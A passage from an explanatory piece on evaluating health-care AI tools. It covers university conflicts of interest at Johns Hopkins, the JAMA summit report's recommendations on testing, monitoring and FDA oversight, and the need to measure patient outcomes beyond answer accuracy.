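But universities have their own stake in AI. Cohn describes Hopkins as investing heavily in AI, training a robot to help in the operating room, receiving help from the chipmaker Nvidia and looking to companies for funding. A university may understand a risk well and still be slow to criticise a partner or its own product. Dredze (2025) lists part-time work at Bloomberg LP, a financial data and media company, on his Bluesky profile, and he has previously worked at Microsoft, IBM and Google. These ties don't show that his judgement is biased, but they do mean that Hopkins would need outside evaluators for its own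 tools if it wanted others to trust the results.

*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a summit convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, would spread the work more widely. Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) want developers, regulators and health systems to evaluate tools together once they are in use, and to involve the people who use them from the start. They also call for better methods of testing and monitoring, a national data system for comparing results across hospitals, and incentives to do all this. Stanford Law School's *Stronger Oversight of Health Care AI* lists wider oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) among the summit report's main recommendations. Dredze did not coauthor the summit report, but Christopher Longhurst, his coauthor on the forum study, did.

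The summit report also calls for evidence that tools improve patients' health, which is harder to show than factual accuracy. Angus and colleagues write that most existing standards deal with safety problems such as hallucinations or with following procedures, and do not measure whether patients get better. Even a perfect version of MedScore would therefore be only part of the evaluation. A tool's effects also depend on its interface, its users' training and where they work, so they have to be measured in the clinic and cannot be determined by scoring answers in a university laboratory. For language models that reply to patients' messages, Angus and colleagues find very limited evaluation of health effects and limited regulation, even as health systems adopt the models quickly.
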